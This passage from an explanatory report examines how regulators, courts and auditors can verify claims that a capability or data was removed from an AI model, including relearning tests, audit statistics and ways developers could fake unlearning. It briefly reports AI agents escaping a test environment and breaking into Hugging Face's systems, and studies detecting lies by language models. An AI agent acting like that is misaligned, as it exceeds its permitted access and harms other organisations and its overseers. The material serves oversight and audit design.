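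Two reported features would make the review a poor check on removal claims in any case. Officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible instead of early checkpoints, but to measure what a removal achieved, a reviewer also needs a version of the model without the removal, as Moonshot had for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, for which relearning matters most. That would fit the administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which encourages developers to release such models.

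California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It does not define capability removal or require developers to test models under fine-tuning. But it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer might well break that rule if it announced that it had removed a dangerous capability while knowing that 50 training steps would bring it back.

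SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further. It would have required developers to explain how their tests dealt with changes made after training. It would also have made them responsible for fine-tuned versions of their models, unless someone had spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning and passed a threshold for computing power. In effect, a developer would have had to consider what others could do to its model for up to $10 million, ten times the minimum budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker on gpt-oss.

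Proposals for full licensing have been less specific. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license developers of advanced models and require testing before deployment, among other conditions. Their outline did not cover how the body should treat a capability that a developer claimed to have removed.

Developers' safety policies mostly set limits on what a model can do, regardless of what the developer has removed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 assumed that attackers might get around safeguards or steal the weights, so it called for tests on versions without the safety training that could hide a capability. This approach is sensible for removal too, although the policy set no separate standard for it. A regulator can ask what the model can do after the fine-tuning that likely misusers could afford, without deciding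 whether a capability is truly gone. If the weights will be public, it should ask before release, because it cannot usefully withdraw the permission afterwards.

### A refusal that keeps the benefit

Data owners have a different complaint when a developer uses their data without permission. Yoon and colleagues illustrate it with reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes out before its answer. Suppose a developer trains its model on a rival's mathematical traces, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. The rival demands that the developer remove their influence. The developer trains the model to refuse every question in the traces, so it no longer reproduces any of the solutions.

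The figures in the table are invented. The new problems do not appear in any model's training data.

| Model | Correct on questions from the traces | Correct on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the traces | 92% | 65% |
| Same model after refusal training | 0% | 64% |
| Reference model, trained without the traces | 38% | 41% |

The traces raised the score on new problems by 24 points, and the refusing model keeps 23 of them:

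benefit kept = (64 − 41) ÷ (65 − 41) ≈ 96%.

The developer has stopped the model from showing its source, but the model retains nearly everything it learned from that source. It also fails the never-trained standard on the original questions, because the reference model can solve 38% of them unaided.

The score of 64% would count in the developer's favour on many benchmarks, because they test whether unlearning has damaged a model's general abilities, usually including mathematics. Yoon and colleagues therefore want a separate set of tasks that tests the skill the forget set probably taught, with the results compared with the reference model's.

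The developer doesn't have to remove all of its model's mathematical ability, because the reference model scored 41% without the rival's traces. The developer may also lawfully regain the lost points by training on traces it has written or bought. The rival should ask for the comparison before then, because a later score of 65% would not show whose traces produced it.

Neither of the other standards would give the rival what it wants. Non-disclosure protects the solutions, which matters if the rival sells them, but it doesn't remove the advantage gained from them. A recovery budget is irrelevant while the model still has the skill, because nobody needs to restore it.

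### When a licence runs out

Training done under a licence that has since expired was lawful when it took place. Suppose the espresso firm had licensed its manual to the developer for two years. If the fee covered teaching the model, the developer could reasonably expect to keep what the model learned, much as a mechanic who leaves the firm returns the manual but remembers how to fix a pump. The firm could then ask only for non-disclosure of the text.

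Alternatively, the fee might have paid for the manual's influence on the model for only two years. The never-trained standard would then apply when the licence ended, and the developer would need to prepare for that in advance. For example, it could train on the manual in a separate late stage, then later redo training only from that point on, without the manual. The two sides should choose between these arrangements when they sign, because a contract that only requires the developer to "remove" the manual could lead to a dispute that neither side can settle by testing.

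### The allegations against Moonshot

Anthropic has accused Moonshot of doing much the same as the developer in the mathematics example. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company alleged that Moonshot used hundreds of fraudulent accounts to collect more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's family of models. It said that this broke its terms of service and that Moonshot later tried to obtain Claude's reasoning traces.

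Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, put the number of exchanges between May and July at over 23 million. The company also alleged that Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, shown the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges to train its models. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September allegations. China's commerce ministry had called earlier American accusations of this kind groundless.

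Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, made a more specific allegation in July, saying the government had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

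Xia's reply is persuasive against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers in two weeks. It is weaker against the possibility that Moonshot used some of those answers late in training, and it does not address the alleged use of other Claude models. But the relayed requests that Anthropic described in September went mostly to its Opus models, so they don't confirm Kratsios's claim about Fable.

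Suppose the allegations are true and Moonshot agreed to remove the influence of Claude's answers from K3. Even if K3 could no longer repeat any of those answers, it might still be better at coding, data analysis and using tools because it was trained on them. These are the abilities Anthropic says Moonshot targeted in February. Anthropic also reports that, in its own research, training on a frontier model's answers could help another model reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contained little about those subjects. If so, a developer could filter out every document about hacking and still improve a model's hacking by training it on a stronger model's reasoning. Anthropic is a party to the dispute, so this finding needs independent support.

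K3's results on hacking tests may be a sign of the opposite. They were much worse than its general scores would suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says this could be because Claude's safeguards block advanced hacking questions, leaving few such answers to train on. This is only a hypothesis, and K3 may simply have had less security training. A gap in one subject also can't establish where a model's other abilities came from.

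Comparing K3 with a version trained without the exchanges would settle the matter. Only Moonshot could train that version, and it would first have to agree with Anthropic on the forget set. Anthropic knows which answers it sent to the accounts it has linked to Moonshot, but it alleges that Moonshot also obtained traces by other means, and only Moonshot knows what it trained on. If Moonshot added the exchanges during post-training, it could repeat that stage instead of training all 2.8 trillion weights from scratch.

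Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 more post-training, so any benefit K3 got from Claude's answers would probably have carried over. An agreement to replace only K3 would leave that benefit in K3.1 Pro. The weights of both models are public, so copies would remain in use whatever Moonshot agreed to.

Anthropic's best legal argument is probably breach of contract. American courts have refused copyright to works that a machine generated without a human author, so Anthropic might struggle to claim copyright in Claude's answers. For a breach of contract, a court may prefer to award damages, unless the contract gives it a reason to order a model destroyed.

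### Do a model's weights contain a copy?

Owners of songs, pictures and books have a different argument under copyright law. If the weights contain a copy of a work, the developer may infringe copyright by keeping or distributing the model, even if nobody sees the work in an answer. Two courts reached different conclusions on this within a week of each other in November 2025.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich regional court considered nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT reproduced much of their lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and that users were responsible for the answers. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights, and that this counted as copying because people could make the lyrics perceptible again by technical means. It also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining did not cover such memorisation.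 The judgment was open to appeal.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty had dropped its claim about the training for lack of evidence that it took place in the UK, but still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy, but held that this model was not one because it did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures and never had. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

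The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence that anyone could extract specific lyrics from the model, while the London judge considered a claim about the model as a whole, under a different statute. A developer could lose in Munich over a memorised song and still win over a picture that had only slightly influenced the weights.

Under the Munich court's reasoning, an output filter would not solve the problem, because the lyrics would remain in the weights. Post-hoc unlearning might not solve it either. Compressing Zhang and colleagues' unlearned models brought back most of the Harry Potter text, and a court might see compression as another technical means of making a text perceptible. For copyright in a particular work, the best test is therefore whether anyone can get the work out of the weights with realistic effort. This test is stricter than asking the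 chatbot for the lyrics, but less strict than the never-trained standard.

Neither ruling helps an owner who objects to a derived capability. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself or a skill that others learn from it. If a model cannot reproduce any of the nine lyrics but still writes better songs because it learned from them, copyright does not normally let the songwriters take back that benefit.

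The copyright chapter of the EU's Code of Practice also focuses on output. It calls for developers to use proportionate technical safeguards against answers that unlawfully reproduce protected training material. This is a non-disclosure standard, and the Code doesn't require developers to remove a work's influence from a finished model.

### What courts and settlements can require developers to destroy

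US copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies and of objects "by means of which" people can reproduce them. Congress had printing plates and film negatives in mind, but *The New York Times* has relied on this power in asking a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models that incorporate its articles. The quoted words seem to fit a model that repeats articles much better than one that only learned from them to write well.

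Settlements have usually been narrower. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries, about $3,000 per work for roughly 500,000 works, according to Fortune (2026). It also agreed to destroy the pirated files and the copies made from them, but it did not have to destroy or retrain any model. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, so the authors had little basis for demanding more. If Anthropic said it had "deleted the books", that would be true of its files but would not show whether its models retained anything from them.

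When Warner Music and Suno, a company whose AI generates songs, announced a settlement in November 2025, they said that Suno would release new models trained on licensed music in 2026 and then retire its existing ones. This avoids any argument about what remains in the old weights, provided that Suno doesn't use the old models to help train the new ones. It is practical for a company that keeps its models on its own servers and already planned to replace them. It still falls short of the FTC's order against Everalbum, which required the company to destroy its models.

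### Can licence terms stop users from restoring a capability?

The developer of an open-weight model also grants a licence to everyone who downloads it, and could use that licence to forbid them from restoring a capability the developer has removed.

The reported terms of Kimi K3's licence are mainly about money. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that a company that earns more than $20 million a year and sells access to models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that the largest commercial products must display the name "Kimi K3". TechInformed reports that the licence permits modification and that these conditions do not apply to internal use. Internal use means that nobody else gets the software, its outputs or its underlying capabilities. Someone who privately fine-tuned K3 to make it better at hacking would not trigger these conditions.

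OpenAI released gpt-oss with a short usage policy under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people modify and redistribute the model for any purpose. Some other developers list forbidden uses in their licences, and a ban on restoring removed capabilities would fit easily there.

A ban of this kind could influence companies with something to lose. A cloud provider might refuse to host a modified model that broke the licence, and a website that distributes models might take it down. The ban would have little effect on someone who planned to break the criminal law anyway. The developer would have trouble finding out that a private user had retrained the model, and once the modified weights had spread, suing the first person to publish them would not remove the other copies.

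It is also unclear which terms the developer could enforce. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, which are produced by an automated process. If it does not, the developer would have to rely on a contract, and someone who got the weights from a third party may never have agreed to one.

The distillation dispute gives another reason for doubt. If Anthropic's allegations are correct, Moonshot obtained tens of millions of exchanges with Claude even though Anthropic's terms prohibited this use and the company ran the servers, could see the requests and could close accounts. The developer of a downloaded model has none of these controls and can rely only on its terms.

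A ban could also hurt defenders. Security researchers may need to restore a model's ability to write exploits to test their own software, and they are more likely than criminals to obey the licence. An exception for defensive work would help them, but a criminal could claim it too, and the developer would have no way to check.

A licence term does not change the weights, so it does not make a capability harder to restore for someone who ignores the term. A developer may have good reasons to include one, but should describe it as a restriction on users, not as evidence that a capability is gone.

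## Can an outside auditor verify any of these standards?

Only Moonshot could train the version of Kimi K3 that would settle its dispute with Anthropic. Outsiders depend on the developer in a similar way for most removal claims, because the developer holds the weights, the training data and the records. An auditor independently checks a claim for a regulator, a customer or the public, using whatever the developer agrees to share.

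Auditors can refute a removal claim much more easily than they can confirm it. If a developer claims that its chatbot never reveals Lena Vogt's address, an auditor can refute the claim with one answer that contains the address, but a thousand answers without it don't prove that the next one will also omit it. How much an auditor can confirm depends on the standard, what access the auditor has, and how much the auditor trusts the developer.

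### What the developer lets the auditor see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, the auditor can only ask questions and read the answers. Grey-box access also lets the auditor see some of the model's internal activity and the probabilities it gives to possible answers, and fine-tune the model on the auditor's own data. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model's internal workings.

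None of these levels includes training data or training records, which some audits also need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) combines access to models with access to records and staff, and proposes four levels of assurance.

| Level | Main access | Rough cost | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off | $300,000–600,000 | Most of what the company states |
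| 2 | Some model internals, samples of training logs and data, staff interviews | $1 million or more | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
| 3 | All models in full, training data, detailed records with cryptographic protection | Several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks |

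These estimates are very uncertain, and they are for broad safety audits, so checking a single removal claim might cost less. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already work at level 1 and might reach level 2 by the middle of the year. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

Developers often have a large say in the terms of an audit, whether or not a law requires one. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so an auditor working under the same terms could not give a model even a simple quiz to check whether a capability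 had been removed. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report.

### Non-disclosure: what 3,000 questions can establish

Queries alone can support a useful conclusion about non-disclosure. Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 questions at random from a large pool of typical customer questions, puts them to the espresso chatbot, and finds nothing from the manual in the answers. If the chatbot's true disclosure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^3,000. The auditor solves for the rate at which that chance is 5%:

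(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.1%.

If none of 3,000 answers discloses the manual, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the chatbot discloses it in at most about 0.1% of its answers to questions of this kind. When there are no disclosures, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of questions, so a limit of 0.001% takes about 300,000 questions. A single disclosure among the 3,000 answers would refute a claim that the chatbot never discloses the manual. It would also raise the limit to about 0.16%, which is still within a tolerance of 0.2%.

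A limit of 0.1% may still be too high. If customers ask a million such questions a day, it allows up to 1,000 disclosures a day.

The limit applies only to the kind of question in the pool, so a pool of ordinary customer questions can't support a conclusion about people trying to extract the manual. The worst-case standard is even harder to verify. If one wording in ten million always produces Vogt's address, 3,000 random wordings have a 0.03% chance of including it. An expert who searches for bad cases is more likely to find one, but the sample is no longer random, so the calculation above doesn't apply. If the search fails, the auditor can report only which methods failed.

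The calculation also depends on accurate marking. If the marker misses one disclosure in five, a clean result supports a limit of only about 0.125%. The auditor also has to test the same system the public uses. Sending some questions through ordinary customer accounts would make it harder to give the auditor special treatment.

Later changes to the system can undo a good result, so Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings list the conditions they depend on and expire automatically when those conditions change.

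### Relearning: why an audit gives an upper limit

To test a relearning claim, the auditor has to train the model, using either the weights or the developer's fine-tuning service. If the shortest successful attempt takes 80 steps, recovery needs at most 80 steps, and a claim that it needs at least 1,000 is false. Failed attempts don't establish a lower limit, because an untried method might succeed in fewer steps.

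An auditor can verify more if the claim lists the attempts it covers. If it lists 12 training runs, the auditor can carry out all 12, repeat them to account for chance, and check the developer's figure for that list. Rosati and colleagues count only the training steps that follow any preparation of the weights, so an auditor who uses their measure should separately record how much work the preparation took.

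A developer who knows the list of tests in advance can adjust the model until it passes them, so the auditor should add some tests of its own after the developer has submitted the model.

An auditor who uses the developer's fine-tuning service must also trust the developer to run the training as requested. As a safeguard, the auditor can mix a few invented, harmless facts into the training text. If the model doesn't learn them, the training didn't work properly, and the model's failure to recover the capability is weak evidence of removal. This would also help expose a defence such as SpecDef, which makes ordinary training break down without removing any knowledge.

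The computing could cost from about $100, as in the largest *Deep Ignorance* test, to $1 million or more, as OpenAI assumed for an attacker on gpt-oss.

### Never-trained: why the weights can't settle it

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor who has a model's weights cannot prove removal by comparing them with those of a retrained model, because different training data can lead to the same weights.

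Each step in training a neural network uses a batch of examples and moves the weights by the average of the changes that the individual examples would produce. Different numbers can have the same average: 2 and 6 average 4, and so do 3 and 5. Similarly, a batch that contains someone's record can move the weights to almost exactly the same place as a batch that doesn't. If this is possible at every step that used the record, the final weights are consistent both with training on the record and with training without it.

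Thudi and colleagues prove that when two datasets come from the same source, one can almost certainly stand in for the other in this way if the batches are large enough. When they tested this with large batches on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the weights after a training step differed by only about one part in a million on their measure of distance. They conclude that the only claim an auditor can check is that the developer used a particular procedure, and that the procedure must be open to outside scrutiny.

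Exact unlearning requires a procedure that produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining without the record. A developer who keeps the old model because retraining could have produced the same weights does not meet this standard, since retraining might produce them only once in a billion runs. One could still argue that if the weights really are the same either way, there is nothing left to remove, and that may be good enough for the person whose record it was.

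The result is also weaker when the material is unusual. One handwritten seven can easily stand in for another, but batches without the espresso manual seem unlikely to teach a model torque settings that appear nowhere else. If a model recites those settings, that is strong evidence against a removal claim, though finding no trace of them doesn't prove the claim.

### One model is one draw

Even if different data always led to different weights, a single model could not show that two procedures produce models with the same probabilities, just as a single toss cannot show that a coin is fair. Suppose a test raises a false alarm for 5% of reference models. Under approximate unlearning with ε = 1 and δ = 0, it can raise an alarm for at most 13.6% of unlearned models. The developer has released only one model, but an auditor would need about 180 from each procedure to have an 80% chance of telling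 5% from 13.6% at the usual significance level.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, designed an audit that makes better use of each run. The auditor splits some data into batches and randomly chooses half of them. A model is trained on the retain set and the chosen batches, but not the other batches, and the unlearning algorithm then removes the chosen ones. The auditor guesses which batches were used in training by looking only at the unlearned model. If unlearning were perfect, the auditor could do no better than chance. If the guesses are right more often than chance would explain, the auditor can calculate a lower bound on the true ε with 95% confidence.

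On a small image classifier, the audit found that one method's ε was above 142.5. The method had a mathematical guarantee, but the proof assumed a simpler kind of model. Even an ε of 3 allows almost certain detection, so the guarantee was useless for this classifier.

A low result is harder to interpret. For another method, the audit's lower limit on ε stayed near zero even when the guarantee allowed an ε of 100,000. The unlearning may have been far better than promised, or the audit may have been too weak to detect what was left. The audit can therefore refute a stated ε but not confirm it. Results also vary by model: for gradient ascent followed by training on the retain set, the lower limit was 0.17 on a small model trained on Shakespeare's text and about 80 on the image classifier.

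The auditor needed at least 60 rounds of training and unlearning for each method, and hundreds for some. That is feasible for a small classifier or perhaps a short fine-tuning stage, but not for pre-training a large language model.

### Checks of outputs and checks of internals

Less demanding checks examine a single unlearned model, usually by looking at its answers. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, tested how easily a dishonest developer could pass three of these checks. They submitted image classifiers whose internal representations were unchanged but whose answers resembled those of an unlearned model. The checks accepted 97.0% of these submissions when the task was to forget a whole category of images, and 97.7% when it was to forget individual images.

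The researchers then built a check that compares internal activity in the original and unlearned models. For each image, it measures four things:

- which units respond most strongly
- how far the overall pattern of activity has moved
- whether the same other images still produce the most similar patterns
- how closely images of the same kind still surround it.

The check tests whether changes are larger for the images on the removal list than for similar images that the model should have kept. At least two of the four measures must show this difference. The check accepted 98.9% of genuine removals for whole categories and 94.9% for individual images, and it rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions.

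This is a large improvement, but the experiments covered only image classifiers. The auditor also needs the original model, which a developer may be reluctant to keep or share, and must trust the software that reports the internal activity.

An incomplete removal can pass the check. When Zhou and colleagues carried out only three quarters of a request, the result still passed in 84.2% of cases for whole categories and 64.7% for individual images. RMU might also pass a similar check for language models, because it changes their internal activity considerably, even though it is easy to reverse.

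Goyal and colleagues also found that outputs alone weren't enough to catch manipulation. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes reported a model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had submitted. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, an auditor who saw only the final predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power was available. Access to the raw score behind each prediction and to all the internal layers raised the average to about 0.7, which is still far from reliable.

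A detector may also fail on kinds of deception it was not trained on. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to spot lies by four large language models. With full access and the most data, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on new types. Zhou and colleagues' check might likewise do worse against a developer who designs a model to pass it.

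### Evidence about how the developer made the model

If an auditor can't verify a model's history from the finished model alone, they have to examine how the developer made it. Several kinds of evidence could help, and each requires a different kind of trust.

A training log contains saved copies of the weights and lists the data used at each step. The auditor can repeat some of the steps and check that the resulting weights match the log. But Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer who wants to avoid retraining already has the log of the original run and may be able to alter parts of it.

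Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, examined how well an auditor could detect such alterations. Repeating an honest training step doesn't give exactly the same weights, because processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Altered steps usually produced errors several orders of magnitude larger than these rounding errors, so a careful auditor would notice them, but in a few settings the two were about the same size.

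The auditor also has to choose how much error to accept. In one example, repeating a step on the same type of processor gave differences of about 10⁻⁸, but an honest log from another type could be off by 10⁻⁶. An auditor who set the limit at 10⁻⁸ would wrongly reject that log. With the original hardware and software and the right settings, the difference was zero, so auditors should ask for the same hardware and software where they can. The largest model in these experiments had 5.7 million weights, far fewer than a modern language model has.

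*The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect successful alterations to be rare. It bounds the size of the set of data points that could stand in for a removed one by

ε^((d − r)/2),

where ε is now the auditor's tolerance for error, d is the number of values that describe a data point, and r is roughly the number of directions in which the data can vary without much effect on the training step. With a tolerance of 0.01 and d − r = 20, the bound is 10⁻²⁰. A randomly chosen substitute would almost never work. That doesn't rule out a deliberate search, since people sometimes find very rare things when they look for them.

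An incomplete log proves little, even if it passes every check. The auditor still has to trust that the developer did no training beyond what the log records and that the log is for the model in use.

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust the developer's account of the computation. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer proves that it ran a stated calculation on particular data without revealing the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies this to unlearning and includes defences against two published ways of forging training records. However, the proof doesn't establish what the data contained, so a developer could correctly run the stated calculation on a retain set that includes a paraphrase of the espresso manual. Thudi and colleagues therefore think such proofs need additional controls on where the data came from. They also expect verification to be too expensive for ordinary users,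 and suggest that a trusted regulator could do it for them.

An auditor can also use secure hardware, in which a special processor signs a record of the program it ran for the auditor to check later. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and be sure nobody has tampered with the chip. Brundage and colleagues include such checks only at their highest level, together with taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. The signed record doesn't cover training on other machines, so the auditor also needs an account of all the developer's computing.

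### Planted records and matched models

The owner of the data can also create evidence. Before giving the manual to anyone, the espresso firm could generate 1,000 random ten-digit part numbers, print one in the manual and keep the other 999 secret. If the model retains nothing from the manual, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that it assigns the printed number the highest probability. If that number does rank first, the auditor has strong evidence against the removal claim and doesn't need a reference model.

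Unlike an ordinary fact, a random number is also not something the model may have learned elsewhere, unless it saw a leaked copy of the manual. An auditor should also be suspicious if the printed number ranks last, since crude unlearning can make a model avoid the forgotten text.

The test requires access to the model's probabilities, and the firm has to plant the number before training. A rank in the middle would be weak evidence of removal, because the model could have lost the number but kept the ability to repair the machines. The auditor must also assume that the developer didn't recognise the planted number and remove only that. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite research in which a dishonest provider could defeat a related approach using planted triggers.

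A matched model trained with the material indicates how much difference the removal made, as in Moonshot's comparison of two versions of K3.1 Pro. It also checks the test itself, because a low score on the quiz can't support a removal claim if a model trained on the manual scores no better than one trained without it. The auditor has to trust that the two models differ only in the material. A developer could exaggerate the effect of the removal by giving the matched model extra training, so the auditor should compare the logs of both runs. The comparison requires one more run of every stage that used the material.

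*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu et al., 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, warns that providers may publish only favourable results, so the auditor should choose the tests before anyone sees the outcome.

### What an auditor could sign

The table gives the strongest positive conclusion an auditor could reasonably report for each standard if the model passed. The never-trained standard has two rows because the auditor can compare the model's behaviour or examine the procedure that produced it.

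| Standard | Access needed | Main cost | Strongest supportable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure, average case | Queries to the system that the public uses | Asking and marking thousands of questions | With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of answers to this kind of question disclose the material (after 3,000 clean answers) |
| Non-disclosure, worst case | The same, plus time for expert attacks | Skilled labour | The listed search methods found no disclosure |
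| Relearning | Weights, or a fine-tuning service that the auditor trusts | From about $100 of computing for a small model to $1 million or more | None of the listed attempts restored the capability within the stated budget |
| Never-trained, judged by behaviour | Answers and probabilities from the model and several reference models | Training the reference models | The listed tests found no difference larger than the stated tolerance |
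| Never-trained, judged by procedure | Training data, code and complete records, or a cryptographic proof | Repeating sampled steps or checking the proof | The developer followed a procedure that excluded the listed data, provided that the records are complete and describe the model in use |
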